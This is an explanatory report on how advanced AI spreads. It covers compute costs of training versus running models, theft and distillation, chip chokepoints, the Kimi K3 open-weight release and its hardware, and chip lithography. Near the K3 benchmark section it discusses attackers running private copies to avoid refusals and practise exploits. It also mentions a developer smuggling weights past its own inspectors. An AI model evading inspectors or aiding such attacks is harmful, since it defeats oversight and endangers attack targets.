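# Chokepoints That Could Slow the Spread of Advanced AI

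## Why a trained AI model spreads more easily than it is built

AI proliferation is the spread of an AI capability to states, companies or individuals that did not have it before. The term comes from nuclear policy, where governments have slowed the spread of weapons largely by guarding enriched uranium, which is hard to make and possible to count. Advanced AI has no exact counterpart to uranium. Building a leading model takes specialised chips, which suppliers can refuse to sell, and a data centre to house them, which outsiders can see. But the finished model is a computer file that can be copied. Most proposals for slowing the spread of AI, from export bans on chips to security rules for AI companies, try to deal with this difference between building a model and copying it.

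### What training and running a model involve

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that applies them to text. The program processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses the weights in a series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token that might come next.

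Training sets the weights, which start out random. The developer feeds trillions of tokens through the model, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Further rounds of training turn this raw predictor into a usable assistant. Inference means using the finished weights, which no longer change, to produce answers or actions.

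Any computer can do this arithmetic in principle. AI chips such as Nvidia's H100 do it quickly because they perform many multiplications at once, and a cluster links thousands of these chips with fast cables so that they can work on one task. Such clusters are hard to overlook because they use so much power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the chips and servers in one cluster of 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage or cooling.

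Researchers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and estimate it with two approximations. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, they are:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

The factor of 2 arises because each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Training includes that same forward pass, then a backward pass that calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) gives the usual convention for the backward pass as about 4 FLOP per parameter per token, which brings the total for training to 6. For example, *Closing the Loop* (2026) puts the initial training of Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, matching 6 × N × D.

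Now take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Training it costs 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An answer of 1,000 tokens costs 2 × 10^11 × 10^3, or 2 × 10^14 FLOP. The training run therefore equals 30 billion answers. In chip time, suppose that an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, around 40 per cent of its rated speed. One chip would need about 475 years to train the model, and 10,000 chips would need a little over two weeks. The answer comes to half a second of one chip's arithmetic. (Real text generation is slower than this, since the hardware has to fetch the weights from memory again for each new token.)

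With enough use, running a model takes as much compute as training it did. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, while running the model takes about 2 × N operations per token. A model of any size must therefore process about three times its training tokens before the two totals match. For the invented model, that is 30 trillion tokens. A service with 100 million daily users, each drawing ten 1,000-token answers a day, would process that many in a month. A group of a hundred people with the same habits would need about 80,000 years, so a small group that obtains the file needs only a tiny fraction of the compute used to build the model.

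The inference formula is a simplification. N should count only the parameters that the model applies to a given token, which in many recent designs are a small fraction of the total, and the tokens in the user's question take compute as well as those in the answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also sets out an extra term for the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. If the invented model had 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, this term would add less than 1% to the compute per token at 1,000 tokens and double it at around 150,000. Long documents and long-running agents therefore take more compute than the simple formula implies, though still very little compared with a training run.

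Developers also widen the gap on purpose. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recounts that a fixed training budget produces the best model at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter (a later re-analysis puts it closer to 25). The hypothetical model has 100 tokens per parameter. At the 20-to-1 ratio, the same budget would have trained a model with about 220 billion parameters on 4.5 trillion tokens, and that model would have been somewhat more capable but more than twice as expensive to run. A company that expects heavy use therefore trains a smaller model for longer. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) cites the extreme case of Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model trained on 12 trillion tokens, around 1,200 times the standard ratio. Developers do this for commercial reasons, but anyone who later obtains a copy also benefits from the low running cost.

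### One copy and a million users

At two bytes per weight, the invented model is a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte in *The Closing Window*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours international limits on AI development. Copying such a file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so an owner may not notice a theft. An owner also can't easily prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Barnett notes that ordinary training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and he calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

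Running a copy takes enough chips to hold the weights in memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the invented model needs at least three, plus a few more to leave room for working data. For a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, Barnett gives 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training and only a few, in a single cluster, for running. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many: AI and increasing returns* (2025) gives tens of thousands for training and a few dozen for running, and Sastry and colleagues also say a few dozen for running. These numbers are rough because the leading companies mostly keep the sizes of their models secret. Firmer figures exist for models with public weights, such as Kimi K3. Whether running a model takes five chips or fifty, the number is hundreds or thousands of times smaller than for training.

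Serving a model to the public takes far more chips than running it for one user. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a model in high demand needs thousands of chips in specialised data centres, and they cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference, or running trained models, made up 90 per cent of its AI workload. A thief with the weights of a frontier model and one rack of servers could therefore query it all day, but could not run a national chatbot or a million AI agents. Chip controls still have some effect after a model has leaked, because they limit how much anyone can use it at once.

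That remaining constraint may be growing. Recent models often do better when they produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each token of reasoning takes another 2 × N operations. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips from a training run could afterwards run "millions" of copies of the model. Ord points out that if each copy needs a hundred times more inference, the same chips can run only one per cent as many. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* concludes that this shift makes securing the weights somewhat less valuable, because the weights are less useful to someone with few chips.

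There are two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. First, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) notes that the dollar cost of reaching a given level of capability through inference falls quickly. A copy that is expensive to use well this year may therefore soon be cheap to use well. Second, extra inference is an imperfect substitute for training. In the data that MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* examines, the gains from longer reasoning flatten out, and models trained with more compute reach higher scores. Epoch AI estimates that, over a range of a few orders of magnitude, cutting training compute tenfold requires very roughly ten times as much inference compute to get the same output. On that estimate, somebody who steals a well-trained model also saves a large amount of inference compute every time they use it.

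### Six routes by which a capability spreads

Independent training is the only route that requires repeating the original work. A newcomer buys or rents a cluster, gathers data, hires people and trains its own model. This is the slowest and most visible route, though it gets cheaper each year as methods improve.

A model spreads fastest through open release. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and no one can recall it. Hackers or insiders can also steal the weights, with the same result. Barnett adds that weights could be read out of supposedly secure hardware by measuring its physical behaviour, and that this would be far easier for a developer trying to smuggle a model past its own inspectors than for an outsider.

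Distillation copies some of a model's ability without access to its weights. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and it also works with answers from a competitor's model.

A customer can pay for a model's answers over the internet, or rent chips in someone else's data centre and run whatever software they like. In both cases the provider keeps the equipment and can cut the customer off, which makes rented access the most reversible of the six routes. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the market for rented computing outside China.

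Published research spreads the methods, but these alone are not enough to reproduce a model. Sastry and colleagues report that the first groups to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 either had a great deal of compute or had grants from organisations that did. Research matters more over time because each published improvement lowers the compute that the next group needs.

One route can lead to another. Someone who rents access to a model can distil it, and someone who steals a model can release it. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge dissertation, Kembery (2024) argues that most existing rules assume "Big Compute", where dangerous capability always comes with a huge, traceable computing cluster. He names five developments that weaken this assumption: smaller models, training runs that regulators do not know about, cheap enhancements to existing models, decentralised training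 and open weights. He is cautious about timing and allows that progress in shrinking models could hit a ceiling.

### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in building, obtaining or running AI that few actors control and others cannot easily bypass. For example, a company that guards the only model with some dangerous skill holds a chokepoint until another company publishes an equally capable model.

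Sastry and colleagues argue that compute meets the conditions better than any other input to AI because it has four properties. It is detectable, because large clusters occupy buildings the size of several football fields and draw as much power as a small town. It is excludable, because whoever has a chip can disconnect other users from it, and a chip busy with one user's work cannot do another's at the same time. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depending on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

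They rate the other ingredients, and the finished model, on the same scale:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them once they are published. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Talent is difficult to control because skill is hard to measure and because, in a free society, people's freedom to think, move and associate rules out most controls. In the table's last rating, trained models score high on concentration because few organisations can make the best ones, but that score holds only while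 those organisations keep the weights to themselves.

The ratings for compute also have weaknesses. A state could put a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. All four properties also depend on current technology, and training spread over many small sites would considerably weaken the first.

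The difference between the hardware needed to build a model and to run it also determines where controls can work. Sastry and colleagues doubt that rules on the use of AI could ever catch every dangerous use, because individual copies run on so little hardware. They conclude that governments must monitor development too. Barnett goes further, arguing that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, containing it means monitoring even small clusters, so it would be far easier never to train it.

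### Whether to slow the spread at all

One reason to slow the spread of advanced AI is to prevent misuse. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), opposes nonproliferation as a long-term strategy but accepts most of the reasoning behind it: AI that is good at coding and science could make it much easier to attack a power grid or release a new pathogen, some groups would try, and a single success might kill thousands or millions. If fewer people have these capabilities, an attack is less likely. Governments also want military advantage. Sastry and colleagues describe chip export controls, including the American ones of October 2022, as an effort to hold back rivals' technological and especially military development. Finally, delay gives society time to prepare. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an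 "adaptation buffer", during which utilities can repair their software and governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. Barnett argues that delay also helps governments keep the ability to restrain AI development later, which they may lose if they let chips and models spread now.

The case against barriers to the spread of AI is that they concentrate power and deny people the benefits. Whoever controls a chokepoint decides who else may build, and Sastry and colleagues, despite their interest in compute controls, warn that such controls could prop up the powerful and entrench authoritarian governments. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues write in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limits on the spread of AI block good uses along with bad ones and become less feasible as the number of developers grows. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan add, in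 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), that the restrictions would have to keep expanding. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to uranium and that open models trail the best closed ones by months, so a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict chips, then open weights, then paid access, and perhaps the movements of researchers. A defence that relies on one chokepoint can also fail all at once if somebody discovers a much cheaper way to train models. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, such as finding and fixing software flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids.

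The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Toner favours limited measures that postpone the spread of a capability, and Kapoor and Narayanan call chip export controls a modest intervention. All three differ from the advocates on how long a delay can last and what it is meant to stop. Toner distinguishes the frontier, which keeps moving towards larger clusters, from any fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper every year after someone first reaches it. Export controls can plausibly reduce the number of actors who build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. She considers them useless against a person with eight chips in a basement, and eight H100s have three times the memory that the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model needs. Her argument covers misuse by people. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, which is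 the main concern behind the case for stopping a model before anyone trains it.

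## Kimi K3: what it took to train and what it takes to run

Kimi K3 is a large language model that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, introduced on 16 July 2026. Its size and weights are public, so it gives firm figures for what a model near the frontier needs to run. At first customers could use K3 only through Moonshot's own apps and paid service, but the company promised to release the full weights by 27 July. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published that day by the team behind vLLM, a popular program for running models, confirms that the weights were public. Anyone can now download, run and alter the model under Moonshot's licence. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* adds that the company has kept back the complete training data and parts of the training process, so outsiders cannot repeat K3's training.

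Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only a small fraction of them for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its network is divided into small sub-networks called experts. K3 has 896 experts and routes each token through 16 of them. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives the number of parameters active for each token as 104 billion, including those that every token uses. By the 2 × N rule, a token therefore takes about 2.1 × 10^11 operations, almost the same as for the invented 100-billion-parameter model of the previous section. But K3 has 28 times as many parameters to store as that model, so memory is a far bigger obstacle to running it than arithmetic.

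### Three accounts of the training hardware

Nobody outside Moonshot has established which chips trained K3. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Moonshot trains and runs its models on about 20,000 Nvidia chips leased from Alibaba, the Chinese internet company and one of its main investors. According to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs*, which summarises the report, the cluster consists of H200s, the most capable chips in Nvidia's Hopper generation. Alibaba called the claim that it supplied H200s "completely groundless", but it neither denied supplying 20,000 Nvidia chips nor said which ones. Moonshot and Nvidia declined to comment. The type of chip matters because the Hopper generation also includes the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules.

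The Information, also citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. No single supplier had enough, so Moonshot pooled capacity from at least two Chinese cloud companies. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of that report, the engineers also tuned the network connections between the data centres so the chips could communicate better during training.

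The third account comes from Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. *White House* (Stan, 2026) quotes his July post on X, which said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars the sale of Blackwell chips, including the GB300, to Chinese firms. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling a model made by the American company Anthropic. Moonshot had not publicly responded when the weights came out, according to Digital Trends. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it, but that argument does not settle whether the chips reached Moonshot.

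These accounts can all be true, because a developer may run experiments on one cluster, do the main training on another and serve customers from a third. Bloomberg's report also mentions a pipeline to Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, though its source could not say whether Moonshot rented them legally or bought them without permission. All three accounts therefore include some access to Blackwells, and they differ mainly on where the chips were. But two rely on anonymous sources, and the third relies on a post by an official who wrote "likely" and published no evidence with it. The firmest evidence about Moonshot's hardware establishes only that the company had the use of H20s. The notes to its announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), say that it adapted some of its tests to those chips.

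A rough calculation shows that 20,000 Hopper chips could have been enough to train K3. Suppose Moonshot used 36 trillion tokens, the figure for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. With 104 billion active parameters, the 6 × N × D rule gives about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier example, the cluster would finish in 33 days. Failed runs, experiments and later training stages would make that longer, perhaps several times over, and chips as slow as the H20 would take much longer still. Still, the reported cluster is about the right size if it held H200s, so K3's existence does not by itself prove that Moonshot had Blackwells.

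In November 2026, a dispute arose over documents that appear to show Moonshot renting banned chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of them. The documents describe a deal signed in August for 32 servers with Nvidia B300s, another Blackwell chip, in the western city of Qingyang. The price was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), which Bloomberg estimated was roughly 350 per cent more than the American rate. The servers belonged to a Beijing company whose website describes it as a drone distributor. It had bought them, with the help of a bank loan, from a firm that mainly sells alcoholic drinks.

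Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the owner and neither took part in nor approved the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records. Nvidia said the firms involved are not its customers and it provides them no support. Super Micro, which makes the servers, said it does no business with them. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained an export licence.

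Even if the documents are genuine, they are not evidence of how Moonshot trained K3, because the deal came after the weights were public. The deal was also small. At eight chips per server, it covers 256 B300s, little more than one per cent of the reported Alibaba cluster, though that is enough to run 32 separate copies of K3. The price is perhaps more telling, since a buyer who pays more than four times the American rate has got around the export ban but still bears its cost. Meanwhile, Washington has been studying how Chinese firms rent the chips they cannot buy.

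### How many chips can hold the model

The memory that a model needs depends on how many bits it uses for each parameter:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Using fewer bits means rounding each parameter more coarsely, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Moonshot reduced this loss by simulating the rounding during the later stages of training, so that the model learned to work with it.

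The released weights use a 4-bit format called MXFP4, so the 8-bit figure doesn't apply to the file people download. Each block of 32 weights also shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight, or almost 0.09 terabytes in all. According to NVIDIA's serving instructions, only the experts use 4 bits, while the parts of the network that every token passes through use 16. A user reported on Moonshot AI's page at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that the actual size is about 1.56 terabytes.

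Dividing these sizes by the memory of one chip and rounding up gives the smallest number of chips that could hold the weights:

| Chip | Memory per chip | At 8 bits (2.8 TB) | At 4 bits (1.4 TB) | Released file (1.56 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 35 | 18 | 20 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 30 | 15 | 17 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In practice, people use somewhat more, because chips usually come in machines of eight and a running model needs spare memory to keep track of each conversation. vLLM recommends eight B300s as the easiest setup. Eight B200s, which are Blackwell chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, fall about 25 gigabytes short of the file size, and vLLM gives 16 as the minimum for that chip.

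The Hugging Face user ran K3 on 16 H200s in two machines. Loading the weights and starting up took 13 minutes. With the weights loaded, each chip had just under 8 gigabytes left for conversations. That was enough for about 309,000 tokens across all the chips, less than a third of the million tokens K3 can accept from a single user. One request ran at 16.8 tokens a second, which is slow but usable. The speed is low partly because Hopper chips like the H200 cannot do arithmetic directly on 4-bit weights and have to convert them first. On 16 of the newer GB300s, vLLM measured 118 tokens a second, and 370 with a small helper model that predicts several tokens ahead for K3 to check.

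Most individuals could not afford this equipment, but a company or a university easily could. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, estimates that a system with 12 to 16 H200s costs 100 to 200 million yen, or roughly a million dollars. Renting avoids that outlay, and Google Cloud published instructions for running K3 on two rented machines with a total of 16 B200s. K3 does not require Nvidia's chips. Huawei and Alibaba both announced on the day of the release that it worked on AI chips they had designed themselves, according to 李 (2026), in *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区，登顶“抱抱脸”平台趋势榜榜首*.

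### Why Moonshot recommends 64 chips

For efficiency, Moonshot AI advises customers to run K3 on at least 64 linked chips, eight times as many as in the smallest B300 arrangement. To process a token, a chip has to fetch the chosen experts' weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If the experts are spread over 64 chips, each chip holds only 14 of the 896 and can collect tokens from many users before it reads an expert's weights. The chip can then use one read for the whole batch, which lowers the cost of each token.

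Batching raised output even on the modest system of 16 H200s. With 54 requests at once, it produced about 147 tokens a second in total, almost nine times its output for one request, and the total was still rising. Spreading the model across many chips can slow each user's answer, because the network between the chips can become the bottleneck. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a separate guide to running the model, specifies at least eight GB300s to run it and several machines to serve production traffic.

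DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reports that a rush of users strained Moonshot's computing capacity and forced it to suspend new subscriptions. The Information reported that the halt came within 48 hours of K3's launch and that Moonshot relied heavily on H20s to serve the model. Moonshot had to turn customers away even though it had the weights, the people who designed K3 and, reportedly, thousands of chips.

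The H200 report can be used to estimate roughly how many more chips a service for millions of people needs than a small group does. At 147 tokens a second, 16 chips produce 12.7 million tokens a day. K3 always reasons before it answers, so an answer might take 10,000 tokens. If each person asks for ten answers a day, a hundred people need 10 million tokens a day, which one 16-chip system can supply provided the requests are spread evenly over the day. Ten million people need a hundred thousand times as much, or around 1.3 million H200s at the same rate. That figure is much too high as a forecast, because commercial operators get far more tokens from each chip than one user did on a first attempt. But better engineering would help the small group too, and the large service would still need vastly more chips.

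### Does heavy inference make the weights less important?

In an October 2025 GovAI report, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord imagines that training compute levels off at about the level of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, while developers use a hundred times more inference to get better results. Inference would then make up most of the cost of running a model at scale, and a thief who stole the weights would still have to pay for it. Open weights would also become less useful to the people who download them and less worrying as a form of proliferation, and the advantage would shift to whoever had the most chips.

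The argument is strong for a company or state that wants to serve millions of people or run huge numbers of AI agents, and Moonshot's closed subscriptions support it. It is much weaker for a small group. If K3 had to reason ten times longer, the service for ten million people would need more than 12 million H200s, while the hundred users in the example would need about 130 instead of 16. Renting 130 would be expensive, but a medium-sized company could do it.

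A group with only one difficult task needs even less. If the task takes 100 million tokens, divided among many parallel attempts, the 16 H200s could produce them in eight days. Buying the same number of tokens from Moonshot would cost $1,500 at its list price of $15 per million output tokens, though Moonshot could cut the group off.

GovAI makes an explicit exception for such cases. Someone who wants help with a few tasks, such as obtaining information about chemical or biological weapons, does not need to serve a model at scale. Heavy inference increases the danger from such a person, because more models can reach the necessary level with enough reasoning. Longer reasoning helps most where solutions are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. Software attacks are often easy to check too, since an attacker can see whether an exploit works.

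Ord's conclusion also depends on when developers use the extra inference. If they use it to answer users, the benefit stays with whoever has the chips. But they can also let a model reason at great length during development and then train it on the best results. The improvement then becomes part of the weights, and anyone who copies them gets it. Ord considers the consequences of this second use more ambiguous.

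Denying a rival a large stock of chips may also be harder when the chips are for inference. In *Ban the H20*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article arguing for tighter export controls, Somala explains that generating text depends more on memory than on arithmetic. The H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, so it can generate text up to 20 per cent faster despite its much lower computing power. Somala adds that a chip one generation old may deliver 60 to 70 per cent of the current generation's inference performance, and that small, scattered clusters can run large models even though they are poor for training them. Controls that aim only at the best training chips therefore miss much of the hardware that can run K3. But supply is still a constraint. The Information reported waits of up to six months for the large Chinese-made servers needed for frontier models.

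K3's design makes long reasoning cheaper to run, both for Moonshot and for everyone who has downloaded the weights. In most models, the memory needed for each conversation grows with every token. K3 instead keeps a summary of fixed size in 69 of its 93 layers.

### How far K3 trails the closed models

Open weights matter more for proliferation the closer they come to the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Moonshot says that K3's overall performance trails two of these, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's own tests show how much the gap depends on the task:

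| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 83.4 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 67.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 49.5 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 27.1 |

K3 beats GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on most of the tests Moonshot lists, so its lag behind OpenAI looks like less than one model version for general work. The lag is larger on the physics problems. These are Moonshot's results for its own model, and some of the comparisons are skewed in K3's favour. On one coding test, Claude Fable 5 fell back on 35 per cent of the tasks, which Moonshot acknowledges may have lowered Claude's score.

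Tests of hacking ability show a wider gap. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and national AI capability, reports results from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon benchmark. In it, models try to turn 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, at 24 per cent, but well behind the leading closed models. In a multi-step cyber scenario, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten.

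The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer who asked for the same attack might get a refusal, and the provider could close the account. No provider can refuse or cut off someone running a private copy of K3, so for an attacker the practical gap is narrower than these scores suggest. Repeated attempts narrow it further. If K3's true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, ten tries have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. A single success in ten trials is weak evidence for that rate, and failed attempts against a real target could alert its defenders. But an attacker who first practises on a replica of the target can make as many attempts as the available chips allow.

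## Chip factories: lithography machines, memory and packaging

TSMC used ASML's lithography machines to make the processors in whichever Nvidia chips trained Kimi K3. An AI processor also needs specialized memory, almost all of which comes from three companies. The United States and its allies have restricted China's access to this supply chain in stages since 2019. China has responded by stockpiling foreign parts and developing its own.

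### From design to finished chip

Nvidia designs its AI chips with software that comes mainly from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, then pays TSMC to manufacture them. TSMC builds the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film called photoresist, project a pattern onto it and wash part of the film away. Other machines then etch the bare areas or fill them with new material. An advanced chip takes dozens of layers. The projection step, called lithography, limits how small the circuits can be.

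TSMC cuts the finished wafer into pieces of silicon called dies. An AI chip combines two kinds, according to an Epoch AI report comparing Huawei with Nvidia. Logic dies do the arithmetic, while memory dies, stacked to form high-bandwidth memory (HBM), hold data such as the model's weights and feed it to the logic dies. Advanced packaging mounts both on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with thousands of tiny wires. A single logic die can't be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers also use packaging to build bigger chips. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

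| Step | Leading companies | Chinese counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (US) | Huawei |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of EUV machines | Shanghai Aishengna |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, XMC |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu |

### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

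The finest pattern a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a row of parallel lines. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k reflects how well engineers have tuned the rest of the process. For a single exposure, k can't go below 0.25.

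The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). They are called immersion machines because a film of water sits between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Their theoretical limit is a half-pitch of about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so a standard EUV machine, with a numerical aperture of 0.33, has a limit of about 10 nm. In practice, DUV immersion machines reach about 38 nm and standard EUV machines about 13 nm.

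EUV light is hard to make and hard to steer. The machine works in this order:

1. A nozzle shoots tiny droplets of molten tin through a vacuum chamber, tens of thousands of them every second.
2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet. A much stronger pulse then turns the tin into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons, and the plasma gives off EUV light.
3. A curved mirror collects the light and focuses it through a small opening. A flow of hydrogen helps to keep tin off the mirror.
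4. More mirrors direct the light onto the mask, a reflective plate that carries the pattern for one layer.
5. A final set of mirrors shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size and projects it onto the wafer. The mask and wafer move in step while a narrow band of light sweeps across the pattern, and then the machine repeats the exposure on the next part of the wafer.

The machine uses mirrors because almost every material, including glass and air, absorbs EUV light. Even the best mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes for ASML, absorb about 30 per cent of the light that hits them. After ten reflections only about 3 per cent is left, so the source has to be extremely bright to expose wafers at a useful speed.

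Commercial machines produce more than 600 watts of EUV light, according to the Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. ASML spent over 20 years developing the light source with TRUMPF, a German laser maker, and Cymer, an American company that ASML bought in 2013. Progress was slow for much of that time. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, ASML's 2007 demonstration machines had sources of about 10 watts, and in 2012 Cymer's sources still delivered only 11 watts during wafer exposure.

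A competitor would have to repeat this work on the light source, make mirrors as good as Zeiss's, and get everything to run together around the clock. It could not buy the main parts instead, because the suppliers developed them with ASML over decades and the suppliers' governments also control exports.

### Chinese EUV prototypes

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen early that year. According to The Tribune's summary of the report, the machine could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. Beijing was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people familiar with the project considered 2030 more realistic.

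Two start-ups have since announced light sources. Langdao Silex, founded by former members of a Tsinghua University laboratory, showed one at a Shanghai trade fair in autumn 2026. The company says its source produces more than 15 watts, runs for over 100 hours and has 90 per cent Chinese components. It hopes to sell a commercial version in three to five years. Fifteen watts is about 3 per cent of the roughly 500 that a commercial machine needs. Tom's Hardware adds that Langdao seems to measure the power at the plasma, before losses in collecting the light, and that it did not switch the source on at the fair.

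The other start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November for a source that uses solid-state lasers instead of the industry's usual carbon dioxide lasers. According to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), its chief executive says the prototype can already help inspect chips for defects and develop photoresists, neither of which requires a complete lithography machine.

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes experts who doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. He says China announced a DUV machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of a factory using it in mass production.

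The forecasts of 2030 and of more than a decade are closer than they look, because producing a first working chip is much easier than building a machine that is profitable to run in a factory. ASML took about twelve years to go from demonstration machines to high-volume production in 2019. China's engineers have the advantage of knowing that the method works, and some of them helped build ASML's machines.

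### Repeated exposure with older machines

Chinese factories can also make fine patterns with DUV machines by exposing the same layer more than once. Suppose a layer needs a half-pitch of 19 nm, half the smallest the machine can print in one exposure. The factory prints and etches every second line, then shifts the pattern sideways by 38 nm and prints the lines in between.

Another method needs less exact alignment. The factory prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the lines, which leaves two thin walls where each line stood. Doing this twice reduces the half-pitch from 38 nm to 9.5 nm, finer than an EUV machine prints in a single exposure. But the method produces only parallel lines, and the factory needs further exposures to cut them into useful circuits.

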